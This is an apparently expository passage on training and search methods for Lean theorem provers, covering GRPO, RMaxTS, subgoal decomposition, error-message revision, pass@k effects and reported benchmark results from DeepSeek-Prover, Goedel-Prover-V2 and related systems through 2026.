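Version 1.5 followed in August 2024. Xin and colleagues had noticed that the first model seldom reasoned in steps and instead strung together powerful tactics until one closed the goal. They used a larger DeepSeek model to add plain-language explanations to the training proofs, fine-tuned the new model on about 9.6 million examples, and then applied reinforcement learning with Lean's pass-or-fail check as the reward. Reinforcement learning raised the miniF2F score with 128 attempts per problem by about one point.

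The algorithm was GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced for mathematics in ordinary language. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. GRPO saves the cost of that network by sampling a group of answers to the same question and using their average reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage of each answer:

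$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

Suppose again that Lean accepts two proofs out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted proof gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected proof gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the probability of each token.

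If Lean accepts a share p of the proofs, the same calculation gives

$$\hat{A}_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

A single success among eight proofs therefore gets +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. With seven successes and one failure, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65, so each proof with the rarer result has more influence on the update. But every token in a proof gets the same advantage. If a rejected proof contains thirty good lines and one bad one, the update makes all thirty-one less likely.

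The model still learns nothing from a group in which all eight proofs pass or all eight fail, but the group's standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, adds a small constant to the denominator so that every advantage in such a group becomes zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops these groups from training.

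### Choosing theorems of the right difficulty

The advantage formula also implies that theorems of medium difficulty are the most useful, because they change the weights most. The absolute values of the advantages in a group of N proofs add up to 2N√(p(1 − p)). For eight proofs, that is 8 when half succeed, 6.9 when a quarter succeed, 5.3 when one succeeds and 0 when all or none succeed.

Larger groups of sampled proofs let the model learn from harder theorems. If the model proves a theorem 1% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one success in about 8% of cases, and a group of 32 in about 27%. Versions 1.5 and 2 of DeepSeek-Prover both sampled 32 proofs per theorem. Version 2 used 256 theorems in each training iteration, which meant generating and checking 8,192 proofs before each update.

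Developers therefore test theorems on the model first and keep only the promising ones. Xin and colleagues kept about 4,500 theorems that their fine-tuned model proved with moderate success. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a stricter filter. The team translated a collection of problems into Lean, let the model try each one eight times, and kept those with a pass rate between 1/8 and 1/2. This left 3,800 statements for a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover and only 1,700 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a stronger model of the same size.

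Other teams set different upper limits on the pass rate. *Pythagoras-Prover* keeps a theorem if one to five of eight proof attempts succeed, and *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) allows pass rates up to 75%. All of them exclude theorems that the model never proves.

As a result, useful training theorems run short as the model improves, because it comes to prove more of them on every attempt. Ji and colleagues saw the number of such fully solved theorems grow during training. They think this shortage helps explain why their method improved the weaker model by 5.3 points but the stronger one by only 1. Hard problems are scarce to begin with, and a strong model has already mastered many of the others.

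Statements that a model has never proved are not a simple source of new training material either, because some are false. Lin and colleagues had people examine a sample of unsolved statements from an older dataset, and over 80% were incorrectly formalised. Developers who want theorems slightly beyond a model's ability have to create them or find a way to reach proofs that the model would otherwise miss.

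### A search that rewards new states

The search method in version 1.5 addresses the same lack of feedback while the model is trying to prove a theorem. The search can resume a failed proof just before its first error or from any earlier point, so it needs a way to choose among these points. Until a proof is complete, Lean's check returns 0 for all of them and can't guide the choice.

Xin and colleagues devised RMaxTS, a search algorithm that gives a reward for reaching new tactic states. Each node in the search tree is a tactic state, and different tactics that lead to the same state share a node. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it adds at least one new node and 0 otherwise. This reward only guides the search and does not change the model's weights. The name comes from RMax, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that gives the maximum reward for unfamiliar states.

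At each node, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

$$\bar R + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{R_N+\gamma R_{N-1}+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}R_1}{n}, \qquad n = 1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}$$

Here N is the number of visits to the branch, R₁ to R_N are the rewards from those visits in order, and γ is 0.99. n is a count of the visits that gives older ones less weight, and M is the sum of these counts over all branches at the node. The first term averages past rewards, giving recent visits more weight. The second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. The weighting matters because new states become harder to find as the tree grows. If the first 100 visits to a branch all found new states and the next 100 found none, the plain average would be 0.5 but the weighted average would be 0.27, so the search moves elsewhere sooner.

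A new state may be useless. The main benefit of seeking new states is that the search doesn't spend thousands of attempts on the same few openings. RMaxTS made almost no difference with 3,200 attempts per problem, when the miniF2F score was 55.0% with it and 54.9% without. With 102,400 attempts, the score was 62.7% with RMaxTS and 60.2% without.

### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

Version 2 gets more successes by breaking hard theorems into easier ones. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, start with DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose language model. General models of this kind had trouble writing complete Lean proofs, but DeepSeek-V3 could plan one. The team prompts it to analyse the problem in ordinary language, divide the proof into steps and write each step as a Lean statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. For the theorem that two real numbers with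 sum 1 have a product of at most 1/4, an invented plan might look like this:

```lean
theorem product_bound (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 1) :
    a * b ≤ 1 / 4 := by
  have h₁ : 4 * (a * b) = (a + b) ^ 2 - (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₃ : 4 * (a * b) ≤ 1 := by sorry
  linarith
```

The keyword `have` introduces an intermediate claim, or subgoal, and the last line derives the theorem from them. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then works on each subgoal as a separate theorem, with the earlier subgoals as extra assumptions. The third one becomes:

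```lean
theorem step_three (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 1)
    (h₁ : 4 * (a * b) = (a + b) ^ 2 - (a - b) ^ 2)
    (h₂ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2) :
    4 * (a * b) ≤ 1
```

This is easy, because a + b equals 1 and subtracting a square never increases the result. Once the small prover has solved every subgoal, its proofs replace the `sorry`s and complete the proof of the original theorem.

A model earns more rewards when it proves the steps of a proof separately. Suppose a proof has three steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the whole proof in one attempt out of 1,000. If it works on the steps separately, it needs about ten attempts for each, or 30 in total. This depends on a good plan, since one false subgoal makes it impossible to complete.

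Ren and colleagues turn each subgoal into new training theorems for expert iteration, one with the earlier subgoals as assumptions and one without them. In the example, a prover without h₁ and h₂ would have to find the key identity itself, which makes that version harder. They compare this with AlphaProof's training on variants of a problem.

The completed proofs also become examples of how to turn a plan into a formal proof. The team selected problems that the small prover could not solve directly but whose subgoals it solved one by one, and paired each completed proof with the reasoning in which DeepSeek-V3 planned it. They fine-tuned the 671-billion-parameter base model of DeepSeek-V3 on these examples, which numbered only a few hundred, and on shorter proofs from expert iteration, and then applied GRPO. The resulting model can plan and write a proof by itself. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B,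 learned from proofs that the large one wrote during reinforcement learning.

Planning makes each attempt much longer, but it lets the large model solve more problems with fewer tokens in total. The model writes an average of 6,752 tokens per attempt when it plans first and 762 when it doesn't. On miniF2F, it solved 82.4% of the test problems with 32 planned attempts per problem, or roughly 216,000 tokens. With 1,024 unplanned attempts per problem, or roughly 780,000 tokens, it solved 76.7%.

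DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 671B model reached its best miniF2F score, 88.9%, with 8,192 attempts per problem. It solved all 70 algebra problems taken from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, but only 10 of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ren and colleagues also credited the 7B model with solving 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger model had missed, but that count included false proofs that had passed the check.

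Kimina-Prover, which the organisation Numina and the company Moonshot AI presented in April 2025, pursues the same goal by working backward from finished proofs. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers started with complete formal proofs and matching informal ones, and had general-purpose models reconstruct the reasoning that would lead to the formal proof. The prover itself alternates between ordinary language and fragments of Lean as it reasons. Its developers applied reinforcement learning to a model with 72 billion parameters. A later version, which *Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) dates to July 2025, added test-time reinforcement learning.

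The Kimina team also supplied tools to its competitors. Ji and colleagues used its translation model to produce their training statements. Ren and colleagues tested their provers on the Kimina team's corrected version of miniF2F, as did Lin and colleagues.

### Getting more than one bit from an attempt

Even a well-chosen theorem gives only one bit of information per proof, and three of these projects tried to add more. Ren and colleagues found that early in reinforcement learning, the model's proof often had a different structure from its plan. They added a consistency reward, which penalises a proof that leaves out any of the planned subgoals. In the invented example, a proof that skipped h₁, h₂ and h₃ would lose some reward even if it were valid. This reward doesn't measure whether the proof is correct, and the team used it only early in training. They report that it improved accuracy,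 especially on theorems that need many steps.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses more information from Lean than whether a proof passes. When Lean rejects a proof, it reports which tactics caused errors. Kim and Yun give every tactic in an accepted proof a score of 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error get a score d₁, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get d₂. The later tactics count as failures even if Lean reports no error for them, because the model wrote them as a continuation of a broken proof.

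They then subtract the group's average reward from each tactic's score and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic. For example, suppose Lean accepts two of eight proofs, with illustrative values d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = 0. In a rejected proof, the first token of a tactic before the error gets −0.58 + 0.25 = −0.33, and the first token of one after it gets −0.58 − 0.25 = −0.83. The update still discourages the whole proof, but it discourages the part that went wrong most strongly.

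By this formula, the model could learn even from a theorem it never proves. If all eight proofs fail, the average reward is zero, so tactics before the first error get +0.5 and the others get 0. But Lean checks only whether a tactic is valid, so a harmless tactic that makes no progress would get the same reward as the key step of the proof.

The measured gains are small. Kim and Yun further trained two existing provers, each with 7 billion parameters. With 32 attempts per problem, their miniF2F scores rose from 55.9% to 57.1% and from 54.9% to 56.3%, a gain of about three problems out of 244 for each. They say their method beat training on the final verdict alone in most settings. Ji and colleagues had also tried to build a finer reward from Lean's error reports, without good results, so the evidence for scoring individual steps is still limited.

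Ji and colleagues had more success when they kept the reward simple and showed the model Lean's messages. Leanabell-Prover-V2 writes a first proof partway through its reasoning. The software sends that proof to Lean and inserts the result, including any error messages, into the text. The model then continues and can correct its mistakes. To teach it this format, the team collected failed proofs, had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair them, and kept the repairs that Lean accepted. During training they masked Lean's messages so that the model learned to use them but not to write them.

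The following table gives their miniF2F results with 32 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning means training without Lean's messages in the reasoning.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With messages, first proof only | With messages, after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 63.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 68.4% |
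| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 76.6% |

The first proofs were no better than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, so the advantage came entirely from the revision. But a revision is also a second try, so 32 attempts with one revision each can produce up to 64 proofs. We can't tell from these numbers alone how much of the advantage came from the messages and how much came from trying again.

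Newer provers interact with Lean more. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) cites two that work as agents, OProver and LongCat-Flash-Prover.

### Goedel-Prover-V2

Goedel-Prover-V2, which a team led from Princeton released in the summer of 2025, provides better evidence on whether error messages help. It writes a proof, reads Lean's errors and revises the proof up to two times. In half of its reinforcement learning examples, it writes a new proof, and in the other half it makes a first correction. With 32 attempts, revision raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4% and the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57. Without revision, the model needed 128 attempts to do equally well on miniF2F.

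Lin and colleagues also removed the error messages but still let the model revise its proofs. Its performance fell significantly, so the messages help beyond the benefit of another try. With up to five revisions and a longer context, 32 attempts reached 92.7%, slightly more than 8,192 attempts did without revision.

The team's second addition, scaffolded data, creates more theorems of the right difficulty. When a proof attempt fails, a Lean tactic called `extract_goal` turns the remaining open goals into separate statements, which are often easier than the original theorem. A mistaken step in the failed proof can leave some of these statements false, so the team adds their negations as well. A general language model also writes new problems in ordinary language, easier ones if the prover failed on the original and harder ones if it succeeded, and the team translates them into Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2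 gets its subgoals from a plan, while this method can use the goals left open by a failed attempt.

The third addition deals with a side effect of training. Late in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 32. Its proofs had become too similar to one another. Lin and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the model it started from:

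$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here θ₀ are the weights before training, θ are the weights after it, and α is between 0 and 1. Mixing in more of the older model lowered the success rate of single attempts, but the success rate over 32 attempts rose at first and then fell, so the team chose an intermediate mixture. They averaged the weights after each main stage of training, including the last.

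The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 84.6% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, higher than the larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model, which has about 80 times as many parameters. But the first training set for Goedel-Prover-V2 consisted of proofs by the two DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models, and the larger of these also supplied corrections for the next set. The small model's efficiency therefore depends partly on computation the larger one had already done.

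### Published results

The table lists the main results from these projects. The numbers in brackets are attempts per problem, and "revised" means that the prover could correct its proofs after reading Lean's errors. The Kimina-Prover figures come from Lin and colleagues. Later systems have surpassed all the 2024 and 2025 results.

| Prover | Released | Parameters | miniF2F test | PutnamBench problems solved | Status in October 2026 |
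|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover | May 2024 | 7 billion | 46.3% (64); 50.0% (65,536) | – | History; passed by version 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | 7 billion | 51.6% (128); 63.5% with RMaxTS (204,800) | – | History; passed by Kimina-Prover Preview |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | April 2025 | 72 billion | 68.9% (32); 80.7% (8,192) | – | History; passed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
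| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 671 billion | 82.4% (32); 88.9% (8,192) | 22 (32); 49 (1,024) | History; passed by Goedel-Prover-V2 |
| Leanabell-Prover-V2 | July 2025 | 7 billion | 78.2% (128, revised) | – | History; passed by Goedel-Prover-V2 |
| Kimina-Prover | July 2025 | 72 billion | 84.0% (32); 92.2% with test-time training (number unknown) | – | History; passed by Goedel-Prover-V2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | July–August 2025 | 32 billion | 88.1% (32); 92.6% (1,024, revised) | 43 (32); 86 (184, revised) | History; passed by Pythagoras-Prover |
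| Pythagoras-Prover | June 2026 | 4 billion | 86.1% (32) | – | Passed by its own larger version |
| Pythagoras-Prover | June 2026 | 32 billion | 93.0% (best reported) | 93 (2,048) | Passed by Aleph on PutnamBench |

Small differences between rows mean little. Later teams corrected some of the miniF2F statements, and PutnamBench grew from 644 to 672 problems over this period. The same prover can also get different scores in different papers. STP, a prover that practises on conjectures it generates itself, scores 61.2% on miniF2F at 128 attempts in Lin and colleagues' comparison and 57.7% in Ji and colleagues'. Lin and colleagues also list 47 solved PutnamBench problems for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 instead of 49.

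The large differences are more reliable. With 32 attempts per problem, the best miniF2F score in the table rose from 68.9% to 88.1% within a few months in 2025. PutnamBench was much harder for these models, and by mid-2025 the best open prover had solved 86 of its problems. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Seed-Prover, a closed ByteDance system that searches extensively and refines its proofs, had already solved 331 by then.

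## How much of the gain comes from the reward, and how much from search and data?

A prover's score depends on its base model, the proofs used to fine-tune it, any reinforcement learning that followed, and how many attempts or how much search it gets per problem. Provers from different teams usually differ in all four, so their best scores don't show which mattered most. A fairer test is to save a copy of one model after each stage of training and give every copy the same number of attempts.

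### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, stage by stage

Xin and colleagues ran this test on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The base model was trained on general mathematics and code, including Lean, and its prompt included three example proofs. ProofNet, their second benchmark, has 186 test problems from undergraduate textbooks.

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
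|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 128 | 29.7% | 50.4% | 51.6% |
| miniF2F | 3,200 | 39.2% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| miniF2F | 25,600 | – | 55.8% | 58.4% |
| miniF2F | 102,400 | – | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| ProofNet | 128 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| ProofNet | 3,200 | – | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| ProofNet | 25,600 | – | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Fine-tuning made by far the largest difference. With 128 attempts per problem, it added about 21 percentage points on miniF2F, while reinforcement learning added about one. Extra attempts didn't make up for a lack of fine-tuning. The base model solved 42.2% of the problems with 6,400 attempts per problem, while the fine-tuned model solved 48.2% with 32.

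The gain from reinforcement learning is small, but other groups have reproduced it. With 32 attempts per problem, Kim and Yun measured a rise from 46.2% to 48.0% on miniF2F. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports a rise from 47.1% to 49.2%. Both comparisons are weakened because Xin and colleagues had used scores on the miniF2F test problems to choose which checkpoints to keep. They did so for both stages, which should cancel some of the bias.

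As the number of attempts grows, the lead from reinforcement learning increases from 1.2 points to 2.8 on miniF2F but shrinks from 2.3 points to zero on ProofNet. On miniF2F, the final model solves more problems with 25,600 attempts than the fine-tuned model does with 102,400. However, the scores at the largest budget on each benchmark come from single runs, and 2.8 points on miniF2F is only seven problems. The two models solve the same number of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the AIME, so the difference comes from easier problems.

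Search and reinforcement learning helped more together than either did alone. With 102,400 attempts, the tree search RMaxTS raised the fine-tuned model's score by 1.6 points, reinforcement learning without the search raised it by 2.8, and the two together raised it by 5.3.

### What counts as data

The one to three points gained from reinforcement learning are only part of the proof reward's contribution, because Lean's checks also shaped the fine-tuning set. Xin and colleagues built much of that set by expert iteration, keeping only the model's proofs that Lean accepted. The set also included human-written proofs from Mathlib and explanations written by a larger DeepSeek model, and the 21-point gain from fine-tuning reflects all of these together. The reinforcement learning stage reused theorems from the same set, so it added no new problems.

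More or better data can help more than reinforcement learning. The first Goedel-Prover had 7 billion parameters, like DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and was trained by large-scale expert iteration on translated problems. In Kim and Yun's comparison at 32 attempts, it solved 56.9% of miniF2F, and DeepSeek's model solved 48.0% after reinforcement learning. The two were about equal on ProofNet's textbook theorems, at 15.6% and 16%, so the advantage from Goedel-Prover's data apparently didn't extend to them.

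*Pythagoras-Prover* fine-tuned a model on easy, medium and hard problems, in that order, and then found that reinforcement learning with GRPO brought "only modest gains". The paper takes this as a sign that the training data was good and left little for reinforcement learning to improve. But Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, wrote the proofs for the easy and medium problems. A gain that appears to come from data can therefore come partly from the reinforcement learning of the model that produced the data.

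Some of the gain from data may also be specific to the benchmark. The Pythagoras team altered the miniF2F test problems by simplifying, generalising or rewording them, and every prover they tested scored lower on the altered set. This suggests that the provers' skill transfers imperfectly even to similar statements, though it doesn't prove memorisation, because generalised problems can be harder.

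Lin and colleagues compared checkpoints of Goedel-Prover-V2 after 60, 80 and 90 steps of reinforcement learning. The success rate of single attempts kept rising. With 32 attempts, the score levelled off when the model wrote each proof once, but kept rising when the model could revise its proofs. They think this is because the fine-tuning data contained few good examples of revision. If so, reinforcement learning helps most with skills that the earlier data barely covered. Because the comparison starts at step 60, it doesn't measure the total gain from reinforcement learning.

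### Why a gain at one attempt can vanish

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 and lower its pass@k for large k. Suppose a benchmark has two theorems. Before training, each attempt has a 30% chance of proving the first theorem and a 2% chance of proving the second. Training raises the first chance to 60% and lowers the second to 0.2%. The average scores are then:

| Attempts | Before training | After training |
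|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 30% |
| 8 | 55% | 51% |
| 32 | 74% | 53% |
| 512 | 100% | 82% |

The model would have proved the first theorem anyway with many attempts, so improving on it doesn't help, but the loss on the second theorem still counts.

Even if training lowers none of the chances, a gain can disappear. He and colleagues consider a training run that makes every correct proof 20% more likely. A theorem with success probability p then has a pass@N of

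$$1-(1-1.2\,p)^N$$

If training raises the model's chance of proving a theorem in one attempt by a fifth, from 50% to 60%, pass@512 hardly changes because it was already almost 100%. If the same relative increase starts from a chance of 1/512, pass@1 barely moves, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. To improve the score with N attempts, training has to help with theorems that the model proves about once in N attempts.

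### New proofs, or more likely ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new proofs or only makes it produce proofs it could already find. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a strict sense no proof is impossible for it before training. In practice, the disagreement is about whether the trained model can prove theorems that the original would not prove in any feasible number of attempts. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning with a verifier mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers that were already among its samples. In their experiments, training raised scores when the model had few attempts and lowered them when it had many.

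He et al. found the same pattern in Lean. They trained the fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with GRPO on 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others. GRPO clearly improved the score when the model had up to 16 attempts per theorem. As the number of attempts increased to 512, the gain disappeared and the trained model fell behind the original model.

To find out why, they ranked the proofs sampled for each theorem by how likely the starting model was to write them. Training often raised the probability of the most likely accepted proofs but almost never that of the rarest, a pattern they call rank bias. Nothing in the GRPO formula favours likely proofs, so they suspect the bias comes from the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

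Their correction, the unlikeliness reward, pays slightly less for proofs that the model already tends to write:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1-\beta\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

R is the usual reward of 1 or 0, G is the number of proofs in the group, and the rank counts up from 0 for the most likely proof. With 32 proofs and the paper's setting of β = 0.25, an accepted proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely and 0.99 if it is the least likely. A rejected proof still gets 0.

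Taking several update steps on each batch of proofs also helps. GRPO limits how far one batch can change a proof's probability, and once the likely proofs reach that limit, later steps act on the rare ones. Each extra step adds about 70 seconds to a training cycle that otherwise takes about 190 seconds.

With 32 attempts per theorem, the frozen starting model proved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems. Ordinary GRPO proved 7,860 on its first pass through them, and GRPO with the unlikeliness reward and two update steps proved 8,065. On the 200 test theorems, the corrected method improved scores at large numbers of attempts and lowered them slightly at one or two. He and colleagues had also strengthened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which by itself stopped the decline but brought little improvement.

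The correction did less well on the standard benchmark, miniF2F. In a larger run, it reached 50.6% with 128 attempts, slightly below the 51.2% of DeepSeek's own model, which had used ordinary GRPO. DeepSeek's model also beat its fine-tuned predecessor on the 200 test theorems, by 87.5% to 83.1% with 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO therefore doesn't always lower scores at this number of attempts. The second comparison is less reliable, though, because DeepSeek's model may have seen some of the test theorems. They came mostly from Lean Workbook, a public collection that Xin and colleagues had used for training.

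Later work supports part of the diagnosis. *CoRPO* (2025), which proposes another change to GRPO, cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that penalising only wrong answers improved pass@k across the whole range of k, while reinforcing only correct ones reduced diversity. Expert iteration reinforces only correct proofs, so it should also reduce diversity, which fits the loss of variety that Lin and colleagues saw during fine-tuning.

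The evidence best fits the view that GRPO mainly makes the model more likely to find proofs it could already produce. How much this helps depends on which proofs become more likely. For DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the benefit lasted to 100,000 attempts on miniF2F but ran out much earlier on ProofNet. Neither result shows that the trained model proved a theorem the original model could never have proved.

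### Searching with a frozen model

Search can improve a prover without changing its weights. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) use the same frozen model as a decomposer, which suggests the next step of a proof in plain English; a critic, which rates the suggestion from 0 to 100; and a generator, which writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan so far. Each round of the search extends one plan with four alternative next steps and generates two proofs for each step, for a total of 32 proofs across all four rounds. Plans with higher ratings and more accepted proofs are more likely to be extended in the next round.

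The table compares this search with ordinary sampling from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B.

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Ordinary sampling | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 32 | 18 of 659 | 26 of 659 |
| PutnamBench | 128 | 22 of 659 | 36 of 659 |
| miniF2F | 32 | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| miniF2F | 256 | 84.7% | 87.1% |

On PutnamBench, search with 32 attempts solved more problems than ordinary sampling with 128. These are single runs, so luck may account for some of the difference, but the miniF2F results, averaged over five runs, also favor search. With 32 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B improved from 9 to 16 solved PutnamBench problems, not counting proofs that an axiom audit found invalid.

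Search outperformed ordinary sampling while using fewer tokens at test time. On miniF2F with 32 attempts, search used about 215,000 tokens per problem and ordinary sampling used 318,000, because the model wrote shorter answers when it had a plan to follow. Even with 64 attempts, ordinary sampling solved only 83.3% of the problems.

Vamshi and Yang attribute part of the improvement to Lean's verdicts. When they guided the search with only the critic's ratings, the miniF2F score with 32 attempts fell from 84.2% to 81.6%, below ordinary sampling. But every proof the search writes is an attempt at the whole theorem, so the first one that Lean accepts solves the problem. Until then, Lean's contribution is zero for every plan, so it can't favour one over another. Since the verdicts should affect the search only after it has succeeded, the drop probably has some other cause.

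Switching the critic to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B raised the score from 84.2% to 86.1%, about as much as the search had added. Using that model as the decomposer as well lowered the score to 80.9%.

None of these scores is much higher than the 84.6% that Lin and colleagues published for ordinary sampling from the same model, and the main result, 84.2%, is slightly lower. Different versions of Lean and Mathlib probably explain much of this. Vamshi and Yang cite measurements by Gu and colleagues in which the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 90% of miniF2F with an older version of Mathlib and 80% with a newer one. This 10-point difference is several times the effect of reinforcement learning or search in most of these experiments, so only comparisons made with the same software versions are informative.

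### The missing comparison

In DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, Lean's verdict helps select proofs for fine-tuning, provides the reward for GRPO, and identifies correct proofs at test time. Only the GRPO step has a clean before-and-after measurement, and it produced the smallest of the system's gains.

Even that measurement holds only the number of attempts equal, not the total compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning stage processed about 1.5 billion tokens. At roughly 500 tokens per attempt, the fine-tuned model could use the same number of tokens to make about 12,000 more attempts at every miniF2F test problem. That would raise its total from 3,200 attempts to about 15,000, and its score would probably be near 55%. The model with reinforcement learning scored 54.9% with 3,200 attempts. By this rough count, using the compute for training or for more sampling gives about the same score on this one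 benchmark. Weight updates take more compute per token than writing proofs does, which favours sampling, but the trained model keeps its advantage on every later problem.

A better experiment would start with one fine-tuned model and give equal compute to GRPO, further expert iteration on the same theorems, and longer search with frozen weights. It would then test each version with one to tens of thousands of attempts per theorem. He and colleagues made part of this comparison in a small training run and report that their corrected GRPO substantially outperformed expert iteration. AlphaProof's test-time training also lacks an equal-compute comparison.

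To isolate the value of Lean's verdict, the experiment would also need a version trained on proofs that Lean had never checked. Pythagoras came close to this in its last stage of training, which fine-tuned it on about 2 million examples and skipped the Lean check for most of them. In a random sample of 2,000 unchecked proofs, 87.8% were valid. A prover this accurate may lose little by training on its own unchecked proofs, but a weak prover would be training mostly on invalid ones.

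## Did provers trained on formal proofs keep their lead after 2024?

In July 2024, no system that wrote its proofs in ordinary language came close to AlphaProof on Olympiad problems. That lead lasted until the 2025 Olympiad, where two language models that wrote in English outscored the official entry that wrote formal proofs. By mid-2026, general models that use Lean as a tool were also ahead of specialised provers on hard formal benchmarks.

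### The 2025 Olympiad

A gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad required 35 of the 42 points. ByteDance and the start-up Harmonic attempted the problems with provers trained on Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. The table is based on the companies' own accounts.

| System | Proofs written in | Problems solved | Time | Who checked the proofs | Official result? |
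|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | English | 5 of 6 (35 points) | two sessions of 4.5 hours | three former Olympiad medallists | no |
| Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | English | 5 of 6 (35 points) | two sessions of 4.5 hours | the Olympiad's own coordinators | yes |
| Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | Lean, plus a separate geometry language | 4 of 6 and part of a fifth (30 points) | three days | Lean, with the score confirmed by the Olympiad | yes |
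| Aristotle (Harmonic) | Lean, plus a separate geometry solver | 5 of 6 | no contest limit claimed | mainly Lean | no |

The models that wrote in English scored five points more than Seed-Prover, and they worked under the students' time limit while Seed-Prover took three days. ByteDance let Seed-Prover's search continue after the deadline and it completed a fifth problem, but that proof did not count towards its 30 points.

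All four systems failed on Problem 6, a combinatorics problem. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. A solver has to find a clever arrangement and then prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. AlphaProof's two failures in 2024 were also on combinatorics problems, so writing proofs in English did not remove that weakness.

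The contest is poor evidence about training methods because the companies did not publish the size of their models or how much compute they used, and the formal systems had the added difficulty of working from statements in Lean. Google DeepMind said it trained its model with new reinforcement learning methods and theorem-proving data, but it did not say that Lean checked the proofs, and rewarding proofs written in English requires some other grader.

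The formal results are easier to verify, because anyone with a computer can recheck a Lean proof, whereas OpenAI's score depends on the judgement of three people the company chose.

### Building a proof from lemmas

Seed-Prover writes whole proofs, as DeepSeek-Prover does, but it first states and proves lemmas, smaller results that the main proof will use. For example, to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n, it might first prove that 2 divides n³ − n and that 3 does. Each lemma is a separate block of Lean code, so if Lean accepts the first and rejects the second, the model keeps the first and retries the second, using Lean's error messages and a summary of its earlier attempts.

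ByteDance trained the model by reinforcement learning with the usual pass-or-fail reward. Some training prompts included proved lemmas or failed attempts, so the model learned to build on earlier work.

For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first writes thousands of conjectures about the problem, tries to prove or disprove each one, and stores those it proves. It then adds the most promising of these facts to the prompt when it attempts the full theorem. This resembles AlphaProof's training on variants, since both systems spend days on smaller questions related to the original one. But AlphaProof updates its network's weights during this process, while Seed-Prover keeps its weights fixed.

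In Harmonic's Aristotle, a language model writes a proof in ordinary language, divides it into lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. A second component then searches for Lean proofs of the lemmas, tactic by tactic, much as AlphaProof does. If it fails to prove some of them, the language model revises the plan based on which ones were proved. Harmonic trained the search component by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether Lean accepted its proofs. According to Lean's timeline, the system was released publicly in October 2025.

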